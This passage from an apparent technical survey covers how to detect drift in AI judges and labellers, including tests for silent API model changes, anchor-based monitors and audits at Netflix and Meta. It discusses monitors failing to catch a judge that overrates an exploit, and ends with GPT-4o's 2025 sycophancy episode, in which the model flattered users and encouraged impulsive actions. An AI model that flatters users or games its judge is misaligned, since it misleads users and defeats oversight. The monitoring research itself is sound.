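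On video of a tennis match, the adaptive method was competitive with the best fixed window, both on the original data and when the researchers randomly swapped the labellers' identities. They measured the quality of the combined labels but did not report how often the window shortened when the labellers' accuracy had not changed.

The proof allows accuracy to change for any reason, including a new standard of quality, but it requires the labellers' errors to stay independent. If every labeller ignores a new rule, such as the ban on refund promises, they all make the same errors on it, so their agreement doesn't change.

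### Supervision drift in biological data

Another possible warning sign is a change in how labels relate to simple features of the input. Shoeibi and colleagues tested this in their study of supervision drift. Their data came from human cells that produce Cas13d, a protein that can be directed to cut RNA. They had abundance measurements for about 252,000 RNA molecules, each in three contexts: K562 cells on day 2 of the experiment, and HEK293FT cells on days 2 and 7.

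No direct measurement of Cas13d's effect was available, so they used a proxy label for each molecule, calculated from the change in HEK293FT between day 2 and day 7. They calculated the labels once and kept them fixed. Models then learned to predict the labels from abundance in one context, and the researchers tested them in another. To check that the labels weren't leaking information, they repeated the tests with stricter labels, built from molecules that did not appear in the evaluation. The table shows the rank correlation between predictions and labels, for a linear model (ridge regression) and a random forest:

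| Training and test contexts | Original labels: linear | Original labels: forest | Stricter labels: linear | Stricter labels: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT day 2, both | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| K562 day 2 to HEK293FT day 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| HEK293FT day 2 to day 7 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

With the original labels, the models transferred fairly well between cell lines but failed across time. The rank correlation between abundance and label followed the same pattern. It was −0.28 in K562 and −0.47 in HEK293FT on day 2, then −0.001 on day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues propose comparing such correlations before deployment, since this requires no trusted labels or retraining.

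But the evidence that the comparison works is weak. With the stricter labels, transfer between cell lines also failed, although Shoeibi and colleagues describe the pattern as unchanged. They also correlated the size of the change with model performance across six pairs of contexts and got −0.24 for the linear model and −0.48 for the forest. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in absolute value with six pairs.

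The way the label is constructed could also produce the collapse by itself. Suppose the day 2 measurement is the day 7 value plus random noise. Subtracting day 2 from day 7 then leaves only the noise with its sign reversed, which correlates negatively with day 2 and not at all with day 7. The day 7 sample also came from a different kind of RNA sequencing, so the contexts differed in more than time.

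The check takes so little effort that it is still worth running on an AI judge. If the correlation between response length and score drops from 0.3 to 0 in a week, the developer can have raters look at the long responses. The drop may be harmless, for example if the policy has stopped padding its answers.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

A wrong label matters only if the model trained on it gets worse. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new data, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovered:

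(student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and a student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. In language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. In predicting the preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

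In those experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested a supervisor on data unlike its training data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier trained on clean photographs, and it labelled photographs distorted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. The differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in one version of the test, and the supervisor was usually very inaccurate already. On images with added Gaussian noise, for example, the supervisor was right 4.7% of the time and the student 3.9%, while a student trained on true labels reached 40%.

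Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights. Training then alternates between updating the student to match the weighted labels and updating the weights to favour supervisors whose labels the student finds likely. With three supervisors, the accuracies on data from new places or times were:

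| Task | Supervisors, average | Student of one supervisor | Equal weights | RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

RAVEN did best in all three tasks but still did far worse than training on true labels. Jeon and colleagues also trained reward models on helpfulness comparisons and used them to label harmlessness comparisons. The student recovered 22% of the gap with one reward model, 41% with three equally weighted ones and 59% with RAVEN.

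### Learned weights as a diagnostic

Jeon and colleagues found that RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no true labels to check the supervisors against. No one could have identified that supervisor from the supervisors' accuracy before the shift. In the wildlife task, their accuracies differed by only about 2 points on familiar data but had a standard deviation of 6.6 points at new camera locations.

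A developer could therefore log the weights and investigate a labeller whose weight drops. But the weights always add up to 1, so they show only how the labellers compare. If every labeller loses half its accuracy, the weights may not change.

Shared errors can also reverse the supervisors' ranking. Jeon and colleagues explain RAVEN's success by assuming that the supervisors' average prediction is closest to the best supervisor's. The student learns the average and then favours whichever supervisor matches it. Suppose that supervisors A and B give the same wrong answer on 30% of items, C is always right, and all three agree on the rest. A student that follows the majority agrees with A and B every time and with C only 70% of the time, so C would lose weight despite being perfect. The student's pretraining might help it resist the error, but the supervisor weights would not show whether it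 had.

### Which errors reach the student

Burns and colleagues showed that two sets of labels with the same error rate can have very different effects. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels because it had no pattern of errors to learn, but it improved little when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. In an extreme test, they included the supervisor's answer in every question, and the student recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without those answers.

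When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The student apparently learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later, so a small set of trusted labels could show when to stop training.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the mathematics for students that are linear in their labels, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen network. In the simplest case,

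student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

where errors are mean squared errors. The student filters out the rest. For example, suppose a student that sees only a response's length learns from a labeller that overrates long responses and also makes random mistakes. With enough data, the random mistakes average out, but the student inherits the preference for length.

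Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors have an average squared error of 5 and the student's error is either 3 or 6. These numbers could arise if the supervisors' error consisted of two parts, 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A student that filters out the larger part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that filters out the smaller part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

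Error rates can therefore be a misleading sign of harm to the student. If a labeller's random mistakes rise from 10% to 15%, a test of its error rate may eventually raise an alarm even though the student is barely affected. If the error rate stays at 10% but the mistakes become concentrated on long answers, the test raises no alarm while the student learns the bias.

Unlabelled data can't show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisor labels and trained students, but different true labels. In one, the student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error of 4.25 and the supervisor has 3.25. In the other, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25.

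A modest number of trusted labels can help in choosing how to weight the supervisors. The expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n for m supervisors and n trusted labels, however many features the student has. With labels of +1 and −1, five supervisors and 200 trusted labels, the expected extra squared error is at most 0.02.

The theory covers only squared loss and students that share one linear training rule, and all the experiments are synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often real labellers resemble the second case.

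## Experiments: a changed AI judge

Suppose an AI judge's average score for a policy's responses falls from 0.70 to 0.62. Either the responses have got worse or the judge has become stricter, and the developer can't tell which from the average alone. A developer who guesses wrong could roll back a good policy or keep training one that is getting worse. If the judge runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can check whether the model files or the prompt have changed. But many judges run on a provider's servers and are reached through an API, and the provider can change the model without telling anyone.

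### Tests for silent changes behind an API

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called nearly every number composite, and exactly half of the numbers were composite. On a list with 95% composite numbers, it would have scored about 95%. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated releases, so the comparison shows how much a model can change between versions, but not how to detect an unannounced change.

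*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a two-sample test for whether a model has changed. The developer collects answers to the same prompts at two times and compares them using maximum mean discrepancy, where two answers count as similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as different from the model Meta released. *You've Changed* (2025) compares simpler features of the text, such as word counts and the share of long words, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

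*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test that is cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the single letter "x" and records the API's log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. On 290 altered versions of five small models, its AUROC was 91.5%, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146. Over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes in 189 live services. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The test also works only on services that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach.

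*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) removed this requirement by using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always return its most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in computation can change which one it returns. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one token appears every time. If a prompt is sent three times, an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens returns the same token each time in 25% of cases. With five such prompts, this happens on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

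This test reached an AUROC of 90% at $2.20 a year, while the best alternative that also uses only text reached 61% at a similar cost. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to a different one.

Sometimes a change affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for partial substitution that uses 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. When 10% of requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that had made no substitution. However, this test and the one in *Auditing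 Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* both require a local copy of the genuine model, which a developer can't get for a closed judge.

The tests can also raise false alarms when the model hasn't changed. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' hidden system prompts can make text-based tests flag honest services. A correct alarm shows only that the model's outputs have changed, and its verdicts may still be the same. The tests based on log probabilities and near-ties can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, so a developer who gets an alarm still has to re-score some old responses to find out whether the change matters.

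### Edits to the judge's prompt

These tests send their own prompts to the model, so none of them would detect a change in the developer's grading instructions. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026), Zhu scored eight stored outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge marked all eight outputs as lacking the required structure with the first prompt, and none with the other two. Because each prompt was applied to the same outputs, the prompt seems to have caused the reversal, but eight outputs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

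Rewording a judge's prompt can change its labels even when the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, using two equivalent prompts, and the preferred response changed in 5 of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a reworded prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point. If all those changes went in the same direction on a five-point scale, the average score would move by 0.075 after rescaling to 0–1, about as much as the largest shift in the version change described below.

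Developers can avoid this confusion by storing the prompt version with every score. Zhu also advises against averaging scores from different versions. *JudgeSense* (2026) offers a fixed set of paraphrased prompts for measuring how sensitive a judge is to prompt wording before anyone relies on it.

### Two monitors and a guard window

Li tries to resolve the ambiguity by running two monitors at once. The main monitor tracks the system under evaluation, which in training would be the policy. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every response, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them. The strong judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's, as in prediction-powered inference. For each combination of criterion and topic, an e-process tests whether the strong judge's average score has dropped more than 0.05 below normal.

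Separate accounts for each topic were necessary because, when Li combined the topics, the main monitor never detected a mild drop in quality that affected only one of them. Separate accounts require a higher threshold. With five criteria, six topics and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is 300 for each of the 30 accounts.

The second monitor is the anchor test described earlier, with 200 human-labelled responses as anchors. After every fifth new response, the strong judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random, and a second group of e-processes tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. The policy can't affect the anchors or their labels, so a real change in this gap must come from the judge.

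A rule then combines the alarms:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "judge", unless the main alarm came earlier by more than a set number of items, called the guard window.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't follow within the guard window, the verdict is "system".

Suppose the main alarm comes at item 700 and the anchor alarm at item 820. The verdict is "system" with a guard window of 50 items, but "judge" with a window of 150. The window is necessary because a stricter judge lowers the scores in both monitors, and the main monitor may raise its alarm first. If the responses also got worse, the verdict is still "judge", because the main monitor's scores came from a judge that has changed.

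### Replayed streams with real re-judging

Li used 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, two collections with human ratings. The original judges scored all the responses, and each changed version of the strong judge scored them again. Li then replayed the scores as streams of 1,200 responses, with the judge changing after the 300th. Each condition had 60 random runs.

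The differences between the judges' scores are therefore real, but Li chose when the change happened. The 60 runs also repeat the same judge change on the same collection, so they provide little evidence of how the method would handle other changes.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, and average scores on the different criteria changed by between −0.01 and +0.07. The number of runs in which the monitor attributed the change to the judge depended on the anchors:

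| Anchors | Anchor re-scored after every | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

In the other runs, the verdict was "none". With 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The perfect result on HelpSteer2 probably includes two lucky false alarms. Li's comparison with other detectors, which seems to exclude alarms raised before the change, gives a detection rate of 97% (58 of 60 runs).

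In another test, the judge model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the responses also got worse. The number of runs with a "judge" verdict was:

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
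| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

In the remaining runs, the monitor attributed the change to the system alone. (Li's abstract gives the perfect TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the results table contains 120 runs.) The median delay was 370 items on HelpSteer2 and 205 on TL;DR, where the larger shift gave stronger evidence.

Li counts a "judge" verdict as correct even when the responses also got worse. At the widest guard window, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 came from such runs. In those runs, the developer would learn that the judge had changed but not that the responses had got worse. After a "judge" verdict, the developer should therefore also check recent responses with a trusted judge or human raters.

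When only the responses got worse, the main monitor correctly identified the system as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. These results cover one topic and one criterion per dataset. For other combinations of topic and criterion in HelpSteer2, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% and was close to zero for verbosity and complexity. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

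The e-processes on the anchors raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. The repeatedly run z-test raised them in 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. When the judge did change, the z-test raised its alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR. Li's calibrated Page–Hinkley detector had false-alarm rates of 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the version change in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

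At 64 responses per training step, the e-processes' median delays in detecting the two real judge changes would be about three to nine steps. No policy was learning from the scores, so these experiments don't show whether the alarms would come before quality fell.

### When the anchors are too slow

Attribution fails if the anchors provide evidence too slowly. Li simulated a judge that scored responses 0.25 lower on average, with some added noise, and used a guard window of 50 items. The table shows how often the monitor blamed the system although only the judge had changed:

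| Anchors | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 200, one re-scored after every 5 items | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| 50, one re-scored after every 20 items | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

With the smaller anchor set, the judge re-scored an anchor for only 5% of items, while the main monitor received a strong-judge score for 30%. The main alarm came about 300 items before the anchor alarm, far outside the guard window. The monitor had detected a real change, but the verdict wrongly attributed it to the policy, so a developer who trusted the verdict would have tried to repair a working policy.

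Scoring more responses with the strong judge makes this mistake more likely. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 and 200 anchors, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the system was 7% when the strong judge scored 10% of responses, 18% when it scored 20%, and 33% when it scored 30%. A developer who increases the main monitor's sampling rate should therefore also re-score anchors more often or widen the guard window. A wider window adds little to the cost but delays a "system" verdict.

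Li measures cost relative to scoring every response with the strong judge. A cheap-judge call costs one eighth as much as a strong-judge call, so the main configuration should cost about 0.125 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.625 of full scoring. The measured cost was about 0.64, and it ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 with the widest guard window. A configuration with fewer strong-judge calls and anchor checks costs 0.21 but misses most drops in quality.

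These figures exclude the cost of human labels. At Li's prices, scoring every item in a 1,200-item stream costs about $1.87, so the monitor saves less than a dollar per stream. Labelling 200 anchors would probably cost far more than this saving, unless the developer already has suitable labels or reuses the anchors over many streams.

### Why leniency is easier to attribute

The version change was an easier test of attribution than the stricter prompt, because the main monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall. A more lenient judge gives higher scores, so it is unlikely to trigger a false "system" verdict even if the anchors are slow. Li acknowledges that this partly explains why the monitor never attributed the version change to the system.

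A more lenient judge can still be dangerous because it can hide a drop in response quality. If quality falls by 0.06 and the judge becomes 0.07 more lenient, the average score rises by 0.01. The main monitor then raises no alarm, and only the anchors can reveal the change. In training, a more lenient judge may also reward responses that it would previously have rejected.

### An unchanged judge that fails on new responses

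The anchors contain none of the policy's new responses, so an unchanged judge keeps the same gap on them however badly it grades those responses. This produces four different situations but only three possible verdicts:

| What happened | Scores on new responses | Gap on anchors | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses got worse | Fall | Unchanged | System |
| The judge became stricter | Fall | Changes | Judge |
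| An unchanged judge underrates a good new style | Fall | Unchanged | System |
| An unchanged judge overrates an exploit | Stay level or rise | Unchanged | None |

In the third situation, a developer might roll back a policy that had improved. The fourth is overoptimization, in which neither monitor would raise an alarm. A "system" verdict therefore means that the anchors provided no timely evidence that the judge had changed, not that the responses have become worse.

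Judges can have such blind spots from the start. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on relevant edits, which should have affected their verdicts, and harmless edits, which should not. On average, the judges kept their verdicts for 94.5% of the harmless edits but reacted to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56.1%. An anchor monitor would not flag these errors, because its baseline already includes them.

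### Judge changes that anchors can miss

An anchor monitor can also miss a change in the judge if the average gap stays the same. Suppose half the anchors have human labels of 0.4 and half have labels of 0.8, and the original judge matches them exactly. If a new judge gives every response 0.6, it is 0.2 too high on the first half and 0.2 too low on the second. The average gap is still zero, so the e-processes accumulate no evidence of the change, even though the new judge can't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

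A similar collapse happened in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which compared old and new versions of three judges on machine-learning research proposals. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores:

| Replacement | Shift on 48 anchors | Shift on wider pool | Share of top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
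| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Its average score also shifted, so an anchor monitor might have raised an alarm, but the average alone would have made the collapse look like ordinary leniency. Some of the changes in the top 30% were noise, because an unchanged judge also varies when it scores the same proposals twice. Replacing the judge added 12 percentage points to this variation for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

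For Gemma, the measured shift depends heavily on the choice of anchors. In the wider pool, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. An anchor set drawn equally from the three groups would show a shift of about 0.06 towards strictness. If half the anchors came from the weakest third and a quarter from each of the others, the shift would be about 0.24. A policy that now writes mostly strong responses would be judged more leniently.

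Zhang and Yang therefore recommend an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. The developer should reject the new judge if it now gives most items the same score or no longer separates good items from flawed ones. The next check is whether the ranking of items has changed more than it does when the same judge scores them twice. If it has, the developer should re-score old items with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the average score has changed, adjusting the scores may be enough.

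They set the thresholds for these checks after seeing some of the results, then tested them on two more judge replacements. In one, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool. The anchors overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT, so they are more useful for detecting a change in the judge than for measuring its size.

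A newer version isn't necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a reliable gain in accuracy in only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families. Both gains were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent improvement across successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama when the judging prompt stayed the same.

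Changes limited to one topic are also hard to detect, because Li's anchor monitor combines all topics. If a judge becomes 0.25 stricter only on coding answers, and these make up one sixth of the anchors, the average gap changes by about 0.04. Separate accounts for each topic would detect such a change more easily, but each would receive fewer anchor scores and need a higher threshold.

### Refreshing the anchors

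Human labels can become outdated. Suppose the company that banned refund promises in March still uses anchors labelled in January. If nobody updates the judge's prompt, the judge still agrees with the old labels and the anchor monitor misses the problem. If someone adds the new rule to the prompt, the judge scores some anchors lower, and the monitor may raise an alarm about a change that brought the scores closer to what the company wants.

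Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically to match the current standard. The developer then has to calculate a new baseline gap, which can hide gradual drift. For example, if the judge becomes 0.02 more lenient between refreshes and each new baseline includes that shift, the judge will be 0.10 more lenient after five refreshes without the monitor detecting a large change. Keeping some of the old anchors and comparing the current judge's scores on them with the original judge's would reveal the accumulated drift.

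Each refresh also restarts the test, which raises the overall chance of a false alarm unless the developer divides the false-alarm limit among the monitoring periods.

Adding human-labeled examples of the policy's current responses to the anchor set helps reveal errors that an unchanged judge makes on those responses. The developer should compare the judge's errors on the old and new anchors before setting a new baseline. If the judge scores old anchors 0.02 above the human labels but new ones 0.15 above, it is overrating the policy's new responses. A baseline calculated from the new anchors would include that 0.15 error, so later checks would not flag it.

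## Reports from deployed systems

Netflix explains some recommendations in a short sentence, for example by comparing a holiday romance with one the member has watched. A language model writes these explanations, and AI judges check them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored the judges during online experiments, when the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

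Three judges each apply one pass-or-fail criterion. If an explanation fails, the generator receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. Netflix drops any explanation that still fails. More than 75% eventually passed. The judges' verdicts therefore determine which explanations members see, but Netflix doesn't train the generator on them.

### Netflix's weekly audit

Each week, human raters label about 300 explanations. The sample includes fixed proportions of explanations that the judges passed at once, passed after revision or dropped. It also favours newer titles, where Kong and colleagues expect drift to appear first. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the trusted label.

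The audit uses three metrics: the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, the share of good ones that it passes, and the share of bad ones that it rejects for the same reason as the raters. For each metric, Netflix scores the judge and every individual rater against the majority labels. It raises an alert if

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

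Suppose three raters correctly reject 92%, 90% and 88% of the bad explanations. The average is 90%, the standard deviation is 2 points, and the judge must reach 86%. If the raters score 95%, 90% and 70%, the judge only has to reach about 59%. The limit depends on the raters' scores so that Netflix doesn't attribute a low score to the judge when people also find the sample difficult. However, one careless rater can lower the limit just as much, and the judge could then miss four in ten bad explanations without triggering an alert.

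The rule also gives the raters a small advantage, because their own votes help decide the majority. If three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a rater matches the majority 91% of the time and the judge 88%.

An alert on any metric, in the full sample or among new titles, triggers re-tuning. A language model rewrites the judge's rubric to correct cases where the judge reached the wrong verdict or made a rejection for the wrong reason. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

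Kong and colleagues report no drift event in a five-week trial. The judges stayed within the limit on every metric in every weekly sample, including on new titles. Live drift therefore never triggered the re-tuning process, which Netflix has tested only offline. The trial shows that a large service can run such an audit, but it doesn't measure how often the audit misses drift or how long detection takes. It is also too short to show that alerts are rare. Even if the chance of an alert were 45% each week, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in five weeks.

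The raters found problems that the metrics missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing. The audit could catch an outdated standard this way, because when such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, and with them the raters' instructions and the judges' rubrics.

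### The first-attempt pass rate

Kong and colleagues treat a sustained drop in the pass rate of first drafts as a sign that the generator has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. They compared four generators using the same judges. Three generators achieved at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four retries, while the weakest still had a pass rate below 50% after twelve. Revision therefore can't fully make up for a weak generator. First drafts are the most direct measure of a generator's quality because the judge's feedback hasn't yet improved them.

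This reasoning assumes that the judge hasn't changed and doesn't underrate a good new style. The pass rate can also fall because the new titles are harder to describe. If raters also reject more first drafts in the weekly ratings, the drafts have probably got worse.

### What a sample of 300 can measure

Netflix gives most weight to the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, which is the judge's recall for bad items. The precision of this estimate depends on how many of the 300 explanations are bad. The table shows what happens when the judge rejects 80% of them, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

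| Bad items in the sample | Rejected by the judge | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 15 | 12 | 55% to 93% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 150 | 120 | 73% to 86% |

If 5% of the sample is bad, one week's audit can hardly distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. A judge whose true recall had fallen to 60% would still reject at least 12 of 15 bad items in 9% of samples. A judge that rejected all 15 could still have a true recall as low as 80%.

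Netflix's sample probably contains more bad items than a random one, because it includes explanations that the judges dropped. This makes the estimate more precise. Kong and colleagues count every sampled item equally, which is enough to compare the judge with the raters, or one week with the next. But to estimate the judge's recall over all explanations, a developer has to scale each group up to its real size, as in inverse-probability weighting.

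For example, suppose the judge drops 60,000 explanations in a week and passes 240,000. Raters check 100 of the dropped explanations and find 60 bad, then check 200 of those that passed and find 2 bad. The raw counts give a recall of 60/62, or 97%. Scaled up to the full week, the judge has caught about 36,000 bad explanations and missed about 2,400, so its recall is 94%. Each bad explanation found in the passed sample represents 1,200 explanations. Because raters found only two, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 81% to 99%, even if the developer knows exactly how many bad explanations the judge caught.

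*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies this estimate for document searches in lawsuits. In one example, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall is 25%. Auditors check 100 of the 2,000 documents that the search returned and 100 of the 100,000 that it did not. The estimate averages 31% over many such audits. In about 5% of them, the sample of unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who audit their own searches therefore have an incentive to take small samples. Reporting a confidence interval would show how uncertain the estimate is.

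### Audits at other companies

*PromptOps* (2026) addresses the same problem as Netflix, and defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people when the cases it evaluates change. Li uses the term for a change in the judge itself, which anchor sets detect. Finding drift in the *PromptOps* sense requires trusted labels on recent cases. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a less frequent check for a recommendation system, in which experts label recent outputs at each major version update and the developers retrain the judge if its performance has dropped substantially. A shift caused by users or products could go unnoticed until the next update.

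A long gap between audits can leave a judge's errors undetected. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that evaluate conversations between businesses' chatbots and their customers. The judges had been in production for over a year when Meta first compared their combined verdicts with independently audited labels from live traffic. The verdicts were no better than chance at detecting failures that the chatbot could have avoided, with a Youden's J (the catch rate minus the false-flag rate) of −0.022.

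The metrics for the individual components had all looked acceptable, but errors can add up when a system combines many judges. If ten judges each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations, their errors are independent, and a single flag counts as a failure, the system wrongly fails about 40% of good conversations.

In later audits, J rose to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.55. Luo and Gao changed the judges, the guidelines and the raters' training during the same period, so they can't say which change helped most. They also give no confidence intervals. Investigations of later drops in quality raised recall from 58% to 80% on one product and from 24% to 81% on another. These examples show that audits can lead to repairs, but the first result can't be classified as a shift because, without an earlier measurement, nobody can tell whether the judges had drifted or had never worked.

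The trusted labels need checking too. Late in the programme, the human reviewers no longer disagreed with the audit labels on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release and its reversal took less than a week:

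- **24–25 April:** OpenAI released the update to users.
- **27 April:** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **28 April:** It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** It published a first explanation, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) records.
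- **2 May:** It published the longer account.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Adding a second reward can reverse a preference. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone encourages honesty. If the two rewards are averaged with equal weight, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training encourages flattery even though neither reward's scores have changed.

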